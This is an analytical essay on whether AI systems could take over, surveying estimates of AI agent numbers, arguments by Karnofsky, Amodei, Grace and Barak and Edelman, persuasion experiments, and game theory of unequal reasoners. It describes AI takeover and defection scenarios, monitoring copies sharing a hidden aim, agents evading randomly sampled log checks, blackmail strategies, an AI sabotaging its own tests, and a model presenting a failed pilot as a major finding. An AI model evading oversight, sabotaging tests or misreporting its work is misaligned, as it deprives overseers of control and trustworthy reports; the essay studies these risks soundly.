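Karnofsky's figures were for a system built around 2036, and training runs are still much smaller than the one he imagined. The largest that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of his figure. If each copy needed as much computing power as he assumed, that many operations would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

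Real models also need much less computation to run than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 needs 100–600 billion operations to produce a token (a word or part of a word). It put human thinking speed at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. At that speed, a copy would need at most 5 × 10¹² operations a second, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure, and the calculation would give at least 3 million copies. This estimate is very rough because it combines one company's training run with another company's model and ignores how inefficiently chips run models.

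A more direct method is to count the chips available for running AI. The same Epoch article estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. If each token were equivalent to a token of human thought, that would equal the work of 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed many more tokens than this to match an hour of human work, which reduced the total to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two approaches gave about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do.

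Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could make from the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33–171 million agents running at the same time on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The range for the most capable models equals 0.7–3.4% of the world's working-age population, though agents can work without sleep. Such estimates go out of date quickly. The capacity for running agents has been growing much faster than the supply of raw computing power, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026).

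AIs can make up for smaller numbers by thinking faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts that a leading company will be running about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. They would use only 6% of the company's computing power and do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed.

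Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million AIs therefore looks less far-fetched than it did in 2022. However, he imagined copies of one system under one developer, while Epoch's estimate covers chips across the industry, which rival companies would use to run different models for millions of customers. The hardware for a huge AI population may arrive years before 2036, but agents spread across so many owners would find it harder to act together.

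### Whether the view still assumes a single goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines the arguments from skill, speed and numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten mental actions for every one of ours. If that country chose to take over the world, he writes, it would have "a fairly good shot" at it.

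Amodei rejects the idea that AI models must be pursuing "a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training brings out some of these more than others. A model might turn on people because it was trained on too much science fiction about rebellious machines, or because it had concluded that it was in a video game. He still worries that some of the strange behaviour of AI models will be "coherent, focused, and persistent", and that some of that behaviour will be destructive. He also expects models to behave more coherently over long periods as they take on longer tasks, which the *Hot Mess* results don't rule out.

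Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they don't expect a single simple goal either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith summarises their argument that current methods will produce AIs with "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", and that superintelligent AIs of this kind will take over and then "optimize hard" for what they value. A tangle of drives can still produce a consistent ranking of outcomes, just as a person with many tastes can have a favourite restaurant. So their argument doesn't require a simple goal, but it does assume that the AIs will determinedly pursue whatever their combined drives favour. It also assumes superintelligence, which is much more than a modest edge over governments.

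Neither work treats ideal agency as necessary for takeover. Both still assume that the AI is persistent enough to carry out a plan, which is the minimum established under the first position.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Grace tests the usual case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should end up controlling the future. But they cause serious problems that people and other organisations mostly keep within bounds. The reason may be that corporations consist of people, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. In that case, Grace says, the argument about AI has to include the relevant feature and show that AI is different.

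In Arbital's comparison, companies have an advantage in work that divides easily, while takeover depends heavily on strategy and timing. Companies can't think faster than their staff or copy their best strategist. Their staff also hold them back. Employees would balk at a plan that would kill everyone, including them, and an executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison while shareholders collected most of the profit. The failure of companies to take over is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if something had a real strategic edge and no human staff.

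This reply makes the case depend on AI systems having the features that companies lack. Software can already be fast and easy to copy, but better strategy than the best humans in politics or war is still a forecast. Arbital also points out that companies operate among governments, rivals and customers that are as quick and clever as they are, and if several developers have similar systems, an AI might operate among equals too. Arbital answers that a project two months ahead of its nearest rival might turn that lead into an overwhelming one by improving itself very fast. This may be right, but it adds a large assumption to a position that was appealing because it needed few assumptions.

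Grace also doubts that human power comes from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A single AI system slightly better than the best human strategist might likewise have excellent plans but nobody to carry them out. This is a good objection to the argument from skill alone, but it is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, in which the AI systems would supply the workforce themselves.

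### Numbers without a shared aim

Karnofsky's argument lacks a reason to treat the whole AI population as one side. Grace points out that it matters how much AI labour pursues goals at all, how much of that labour serves the AI systems' own goals, and how much of that goes into taking over. Suppose 100 million agents are running. If one in 100 pursued its own aims against its users' wishes, and one in ten of those shared an aim that a takeover would serve, the AI side would have 100,000 members. That is as many as worked on the Manhattan Project, so it could be very dangerous. But people would vastly outnumber it, and so would the other 99.9 million agents, many of which people could use to look for it.

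Those fractions are invented, and they could change suddenly. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who hate their government don't attack it until they see a chance of winning together. If AI agents behave this way, counting the openly rebellious ones could greatly underestimate how many would rebel given a good chance. Copies of one model might react to the same opportunity in the same way without discussing it, though they might also all fall for the same trick. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents can act together like this.

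The objection applies to humans as well. Five billion people of working age can't be counted as a single side any more than 100 million agents can. Most of them would be at work or asleep when a takeover began, and many might not believe it was happening. The outcome would depend on how many agents acted together at the decisive moment, and how many people, with whatever machines still worked for them, organised in time to stop the agents.

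## The case that a strategic edge would not beat humans equipped with AI

The people trying to stop a takeover would also have AI, which they could use to find security flaws, trace payments, search intercepted messages and test their plans. According to the third position, this would cancel out most of the attacker's advantage, because whatever made AI better at attacking would usually also make it better at helping people defend.

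In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman imagine a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm that consists entirely of AI. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including hacking, marketing and parts of science, but they doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. They also doubt that a power-seeking AI system would have much of an advantage over humanity.

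### Why an AI gains more as an engineer than as a chief executive

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how people can judge the result. A goal is short-term if people can evaluate the result by itself, as engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. A goal is long-term if nobody can be confident in the plan until someone has carried it out, as with raising a company's value over ten years. They call systems with only short-term goals "short-term AI", which is tool AI in a broad sense that includes systems that drive cars or trade shares.

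Their argument has six steps:

1. A takeover needs a powerful AI system with long-term goals. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build one.
2. That system would have to overpower humans who have short-term AI, not humans alone.
3. Short-term AI can supply most of the power of AI, because hacking, engineering and much of science consist of work that people can check.
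4. The attacker's main remaining advantage would be better long-term strategy.
5. Better strategy gains less and less as plans reach further ahead, because large social systems are chaotic and nobody can predict them far in advance.
6. The attacker would therefore probably not have an overwhelming advantage.

Computers have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but for a day several months away, even the best model does little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect similar limits on forecasting economies and politics, because these involve so many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another.

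A simple calculation shows how little extra accuracy can achieve. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at *e*, doubles every week, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches *L*. The forecast then lasts for

*T* = log₂(*L* / *e*) weeks

If *L* is 100 and *e* is 1, the forecast lasts about 6.6 weeks. A forecaster who starts with a thousandth of the error gets 16.6 weeks, only ten weeks more.

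Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI chief executive would have little use for what they call "three-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too intricate for people to follow. Such a strategy might require a company to accept heavy losses now on the basis of a huge tree of possible future moves and countermoves. The board would have to trust the AI blindly, and the first unforeseen event could make most of the tree irrelevant. An AI adviser could instead recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a strategy that a human chief executive can understand and check against the sales figures.

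But a strategist that revised its plan every week wouldn't have to predict everything in advance. It would only need to predict slightly further ahead than its opponent each time, and ten weeks is a long time if the opponent takes months to react. Humans with AI advisers could revise their plans too, so the result would depend partly on how quickly they acted on the advice. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI would need to find only one area in which intricate strategy gives it an advantage.

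Another commenter objected to the distinction between engineers and leaders. Mathematicians may follow a programme for decades before it produces a proof, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If so, leaders may make long-term plans less often than the argument assumes, and a system that planned further ahead could gain a larger advantage.

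### What the test scores of Swedish leaders can show

Barak and Edelman support their claim about strategy with data that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. The cognitive scores have a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
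| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the average head of a large company scored at about the 80th percentile and the average doctor at about the 88th, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

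These figures describe who gets each job, not how much a higher score would help someone do it. Medical schools select for academic ability, while voters and company boards also look for contacts, trustworthiness and charm. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, as one would expect if ability mattered more when more was at stake. Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer bosses, but find this implausible because companies already pay their bosses so much. Their argument assumes that companies choose well, and the share-price jumps after sackings give some reason to doubt that they do.

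The averages also span less than one standard deviation of human ability. They can't show what would happen if a strategist thought 50 times as fast as a person or worked on a thousand problems at once. They do support the narrower claim that high intelligence alone doesn't bring people power. Grace makes the same point with American incomes, noting that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

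### Shared knowledge, tools and trust

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he can use the knowledge that millions of people have built up, and the banks, shops and communications through which they work together. An AI system only slightly cleverer than Bob would also get most of its power from its place in society, and people could refuse to let it own property, sign contracts or hold office. It also wouldn't get rich by working if its owners kept what it earned.

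She admits that this may not protect people for long. AI systems can probably absorb humanity's written knowledge better than any person can, and she guesses that they will be better at coordinating too. They could then become more powerful than people even if power comes from shared knowledge and coordination rather than individual brilliance.

Grace agrees with Barak and Edelman that AI agents should be compared with humans who have AI tools, and that those humans become more capable as the tools improve. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the image generators of late 2022. An agent would still have some advantages over a person with an equally capable tool, because it could keep the final goal in mind at every stage and would not lose time passing work back and forth. Similarly, someone who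 is good at mental arithmetic does calculations more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator, but the time spent fetching it hardly matters for a large financial decision. Grace therefore expects agents to do best in fast-changing situations, and people with tools to come close to them on large, important tasks. A takeover could involve both, with months of preparation and then a few hours in which the defenders had to react.

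Distrust would also hold AI systems back. An employer who can't tell what goals a system has has a reason to prefer people working with tools, even if they perform slightly worse, especially for sensitive work. This reason weakens as the performance gap grows, because a company that refuses the better system may lose customers to one that accepts the risk.

Grace's last point is that some tasks leave little headroom, or room to improve on human performance. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, because the human already plays perfectly. Forks are already so good that even a brilliant designer could improve them little. Chaotic systems may also leave little headroom, because they are too hard for anyone to predict.

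Grace makes an exception for zero-sum contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player in such a contest needs only to be better than the opponent, so a small improvement can be valuable even if it would hardly matter to someone working alone. She concludes that AI systems probably could beat humans in these contests, though they would win only what the humans had to lose, which in a takeover would be control of the world. Limited room to improve on human performance therefore doesn't rule out human defeat, unless the humans' own AI closes the gap.

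### AI agents at work

A fair test of Barak and Edelman's thought experiment would give two firms the same AI staff, put a person in charge of one and an AI in charge of the other, and compare them after several years. Business trials with new models are much more modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable company. The model was newly released, so the trial could not show how well it would run a company for years. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick describes the model as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some areas. That standard leaves out dealing with other people, which takes up much of a chief executive's day.

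The evidence is better for self-contained projects. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Decoder reports that agents get up to 24 hours of computing time per project and that a second agent criticises their drafts as a demanding client would. According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when the record holder, Claude Fable 5, still failed about five projects in six.

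Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, from designing charts to planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

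Newer models were given the test in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempts.

These results fit the view that AI does best where people can easily check the work. They don't confirm the claim about long horizons, because a chart or a research plan is also a short-term product in Barak and Edelman's sense. The models fell short at engineering and analysis, and no one had yet properly tested them as leaders.

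Games give mixed evidence of AI models' strategic ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a card game of strategy and chance, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in a test described in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from their mistakes. A system that can't learn as it works would find it hard to run a campaign lasting years, unless its developers kept retraining it or it kept very good notes.

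### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were particularly sceptical that AI could manipulate people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows that superior intelligence has limits. Since then, researchers have compared AI with some of the most persuasive people they could find.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Other participants chatted about something non-political, as a baseline.

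| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

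The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

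This is a clear example of a relative edge that doesn't depend on deeper reasoning, and people could gain it by using AI. The debaters had practised with AI but argued without it. A campaigner who let a chatbot write the replies would presumably be as fast as the AI. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers, so a charity would have good reason to use a chatbot.

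The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants had also agreed to these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that waited for an economic policy to come up in conversation, then covertly argued against the user's view on it. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point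 on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Getting people's attention may therefore be harder than changing their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise found no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the same models. This makes a takeover that relies on winning over the public less likely, but it is less reassuring about a plan that needs only a few accomplices, such as an administrator with the right password. An AI could look for unusually receptive people and talk to them for months, and average shifts in opinion on British policy don't measure how well that would work.

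### Which premises from 2022 no longer hold

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true, because AI companies now use it to train models that reason at length, write software and work as agents.

They also expected long tasks to be very hard to learn. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step attempt succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from. Developers have made more progress than this calculation suggests, partly because software agents can run tests, go back and try again. The problem remains serious in politics and war, where nobody can restart from an earlier position.

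Their doubts about manipulation also need revising, at least for conversations that people choose to have. But they described the AI of 2022 as not yet able to replace software engineers, and the great improvement since then has given better tools to defenders as well as attackers. No direct test has confirmed or refuted their central claim that superior planning stops giving an advantage beyond some horizon.

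### Whether the helpers would stay on the human side

The third position counts AI tools as part of human strength. The main reply is that those tools may have the same weights as the attacker, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. If a company used copies of a model to watch for misconduct by other copies, the monitoring copies would share any hidden aim the model had. Models from different companies might also develop similar aims through similar training. Karnofsky's argument assumes the extreme case, in which all AI systems join the same side.

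Changing sides matters more than breaking down. Let *H* be the strength of the people themselves, *A* that of their AI helpers and *B* that of the attacker, and suppose for simplicity that strengths add up. If a fraction *q* of the helpers joins the attacker, humans remain stronger only if

*H* + (1 − *q*)*A* > *B* + *qA*

With *H* at 10, *A* at 60 and *B* at 40, humans begin with 70 against 40, but they lose their lead if a quarter of the helpers defect. If helpers stopped working instead of defecting, half of them would have to stop before humans lost their lead.

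The AI helpers could also fail even if they had no goals of their own. Copies of one model may all overlook the same security flaw. In Epoch AI's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model may be unreliable at checking its own work. Grace also raises the possibility that developers may be unable to train a sufficiently capable tool without producing an agent. People would then have to choose between weaker tools and helpers with goals of their own.

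Barak and Edelman reply that researchers may be able to extract useful parts of a system with long-term goals and use them without those goals. They also argue that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people could use work from a system they distrust. For example, people could have it write a mathematical proof that a program is secure, then check the proof with simple software that has no goals.

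Barak and Edelman also argue that training on short tasks gives a system no particular reason to develop long-term goals. An AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work, for instance, could sabotage one test, accepting a low score now to collect easy rewards later. But training that rewards each task separately never rewards that sacrifice. They admit that long-term goals might still appear by accident, though they think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term system exactly the right goals. For all the AI helpers to defect, they would also have to develop roughly the same goal.

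This counter-reply is strongest for code, proofs and other work that people can check. It is weaker for an intelligence assessment or advice on whether to shut down a data centre, because officials may have no independent way to judge it. Checks also take time, and a defender who waits for them loses some of the speed that AI was supposed to provide. Training on longer tasks weakens the argument about rewards, and if Amodei is right that models absorb motives from human writing, goals could also come from sources other than rewards. Using models from several developers would reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but only if their training differed enough.

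The three positions therefore differ on how much it helps to reason better than an opponent, when small advantages add up to a decisive one, and how far good strategy can make up for fewer resources. They also differ in their assumptions about how well human institutions perform and whether AI systems that are far from ideal agents can coordinate.

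## What game theory says when one player reasons better than the other

Game theorists usually assume that all players reason perfectly, which rules out contests between a clever player and a less clever one. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have studied such contests by limiting a player's memory, speed or depth of thought. Depending on the game, the better reasoner may take everything, gain nothing, or end up with less than a simpler player would have got.

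### Players with limited memory

In matching pennies, Ann and Carl each lay down a coin, showing heads or tails. Ann wins a point from Carl if the coins differ, and Carl wins a point from Ann if they match, so the game is zero-sum.

Ann's security level is the average payoff she can guarantee whatever Carl does. If she follows a fixed pattern and Carl knows it, he can match her every time, so it guarantees her only −1 a round. If she tosses her coin, Carl can't match it more than half the time however clever he is, so she guarantees herself 0.

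In a repeated game, the same players play again and again, see each other's earlier moves and care about their long-run average payoff. A strategy must specify a move for every possible history. Ten rounds of matching pennies have about a million possible histories (4¹⁰), and no person could memorize a separate instruction for each.

Game theorists model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the current state and the opponent's latest move determine the next state. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) gives the example of a two-state machine that repeats one move until the opponent makes a move that triggers punishment, then switches to another move forever. A machine with one state can only repeat the same move. The number of states measures memory, and a player with *b* bits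 of memory has 2ᵇ states.

### Facing an opponent without limits

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, matched a player who must use a finite automaton against an opponent with no such limit. In a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player has a strategy that drives the other's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself, however large the automaton is. In matching pennies that level is −1, so the automaton loses every round from some point on, because its states fix its moves and it can't choose them randomly.

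A guess-and-check method shows how this can happen. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes it for matching pennies, also called odds and evens. Carl lists every machine that Ann might be using, assumes that she has the first one, and plays the moves that would beat it. When a prediction fails, he crosses that machine off and tries the next. There are 128 possible machines with two states and about 1.6 billion with five, so the search could be long, but it has to end. Carl can shorten it by always predicting what most of the remaining machines would do. Each failed prediction then eliminates at least half of them, so he makes at most 30 mistakes against a machine with five states.

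This result is strong theoretical support for the view that AI takeover requires only better strategy than human institutions, because it shows how badly a predictable player can do. But the winner has unlimited memory and time, so it is close to the ideal agent that this view says takeover doesn't require.

### What a modest advantage in memory is worth

Ben-Porath's main theorem concerns two players who both have limits. Suppose Ann's machine has *n* states and Carl's has *Q*(*n*), which is at least as many. Each may choose at random among the machines of their size before play begins. Ben-Porath proved that if

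ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* → 0 as *n* → ∞

then Ann's payoff under best play approaches what she would get in a single round between players who can randomise freely. In matching pennies that is 0. The condition holds if Carl has *n*² states, or *n*¹⁰, or any other polynomial in *n*, so an advantage of that kind becomes worthless as both machines grow. If Carl's memory grows exponentially and fast enough, he can hold Ann down to −1.

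In matching pennies, Carl needs about 2ⁿ states to win all but a finite number of rounds against every machine with *n* states. Makarov proved that 2ⁿ states multiplied by some polynomial in *n* are enough, and that a much smaller machine can't do it. Neyman and Spencer's *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008) reports that Carl still wins nearly every round with about 1.999ⁿ states, but leaves open how well he would do with a much slower exponential, such as 1.1ⁿ.

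These differences are enormous. If Ann had 40 bits (five bytes) of memory, Carl would need about 2⁴⁰ bits (137 gigabytes) to beat whatever she chose.

Ann protects herself by choosing at random. Before the game, she tosses a coin *n* times, stores the results as a loop of *n* states and plays the loop repeatedly. Carl could easily beat any loop he knew, but there are 2ⁿ possible loops and he must choose his machine before he knows which one he faces. Suppose Ann's loop has 1,000 moves and Carl's machine has a million states. Each time the loop restarts, the state his machine is in determines how it will guess from there on. From any given state, it would match 600 or more of the 1,000 tosses for only about one loop in seven billion. Even with a million possible starting states, it can do that well against at most about one loop in 7,000.

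A company that checks on its AI agents, some of which may be looking for a chance to act unobserved, is playing a similar game. If inspectors choose which logs to read at random, the agents gain nothing from being much better at prediction. But random selection guarantees the company only the value of the game, which may be poor if it can read just one log in 10,000. It also protects only against the moves the company knows about.

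The theorem also assumes that Ann makes the best possible use of her small memory, since Ben-Porath lets players consider every strategy up to their size. Human institutions rarely do this, and Carl may then need far less memory. If he knows Ann's machine exactly, he can track it with a copy that has *n* states. If he knows everything except which state it starts in, Makarov shows that *n*² states are enough. The exponential requirement applies when Carl knows nothing about Ann's machine, but a government's published procedures and decades of recorded decisions reveal something about how it will act.

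*Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how little a player can need to exploit a predictable opponent. One player, the learner, counts how often the other has made each move and picks the best reply to those frequencies. The other, the informed player, knows both players' payoffs. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number goes to the informed player and the second to the learner.

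| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Down | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players learned by counting, they would settle on Up and Left, and the informed player would get 6. Instead, the informed player repeats a cycle of one Up and five Downs. Middle then ties with Right as the learner's best reply, and playing Up slightly more often would break the tie in Middle's favor. The informed player's average rises to (10 + 5 × 15) / 6 ≈ 14.17, while the learner's falls from 10 to about 7.8. The informed player only needs to know what the learner wants and how it learns, and doesn't need an exponential advantage.

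An advantage in speed can be limited in the same way as an advantage in memory. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) models games in which payoffs shrink with every step of computation, so a faster computer has the same effect as more patience. In one game, a player names a whole number and the other wins by finding its prime factors. An ideal reasoner would always find them. But in the model, the player who names the number can do well if factoring is hard on average and the opponent's speed advantage is no more than polynomial. A slower side can therefore hold off a faster one by setting problems that are easy to pose and very hard to solve, as long as the faster side doesn't discover a shortcut.

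### When being unable to reason is an advantage

Most conflicts are not zero-sum. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves loses to one who doesn't, but if neither swerves, they crash. The payoffs below come from *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman 2013). The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

| | Carl yields | Carl holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
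| Ann holds out | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann and Carl play repeatedly and both reason well, they might take turns yielding and average 2 each. Suppose instead that Ann uses a machine with one state, which always holds out. Carl soon realizes this. He can yield and get 1, or hold out and get −10, so from then on he yields every round and Ann gets 3.

In Gilboa and Samet's article, subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", the weaker player gains an advantage through what they call "blackmail". The weaker player is restricted to connected automata, machines that an opponent's moves can never trap permanently in one part of their behaviour. The rational player can therefore experiment without lasting harm. It has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does, which is to find out which machine it faces and then give the best reply. The weaker player can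 count on this and choose a machine to which the best reply is surrender.

This kind of blackmail works only if the victim is clever enough to recognise that the other player won't back down. Against another machine that always held out, Ann would get −10 in every round. An AI system that could quickly recognise when a government was unable to back down would be easier to blackmail than one that couldn't. A government with excellent advisers would be similarly vulnerable to a crude AI system that nobody can recall.

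In Seeman's own version of the game, each player can factor a large number or leave it to the other, and both suffer if neither does it. One player has a quantum computer and the other has an ordinary one that can't do the job. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, gives the player with the ordinary computer a payoff of 3. If someone gave that player a quantum computer too, there would be two more equilibria, and the player's payoff would be 1 in both. Seeman concludes that the player would refuse the gift.

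The player might still get 3 after the upgrade, so that example shows only a risk of loss. In another of Seeman's examples, the upgrade is certain to leave the player worse off.

| | Carl plays Left | Carl plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Ann prefers Bottom whatever Carl does, so he plays Left and she gets 3. Suppose Top becomes easier for her and pays her 2 more in both columns. Top is now her better move whatever Carl does, so he switches to Right and she gets 0. Getting better at Top has left her worse off because Carl no longer has to worry that she will play Bottom.

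Shared limits can even help both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting, whatever the other does. If two perfect reasoners know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in the last one, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Then they have no reason to cooperate in the 99th, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can still cooperate. A player modelled as a machine with fewer than 100 states can't count to the last round while both sides keep cooperating, so it can't wait until then to defect.

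### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that a simple strategy can enforce an unfair share when the game is repeated, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible.

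Their extortionate strategies need to remember only the previous round. This one has an extortion factor of 3:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Let *s*ₓ be the extortioner's long-run average payoff and *s*ᵧ the opponent's. Whatever the opponent does,

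*s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1, and the extortioner's average score always exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. If the opponent always cooperates, the share *c* of rounds in which the extortioner also cooperates satisfies *c* = (9/13)*c* + (7/13)(1 − *c*), so *c* = 7/11. The extortioner then averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73, and the opponent averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91.

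| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| In half the rounds, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent who makes small changes and keeps whatever raises its own score will drift towards full cooperation, which raises the extortioner's score even more. According to Press and Dyson, only a player with a theory of mind, meaning a model of the other's aims and thinking, can do better. Such a player sees that the extortioner needs its cooperation and may refuse to give it. Compared with full cooperation, refusal lowers the victim's score by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. The contest then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

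In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against a computer that used either extortion or a generous strategy, which never scores more than its opponent. Some played 60 rounds and others 500, and only half of the students knew they were facing a computer.

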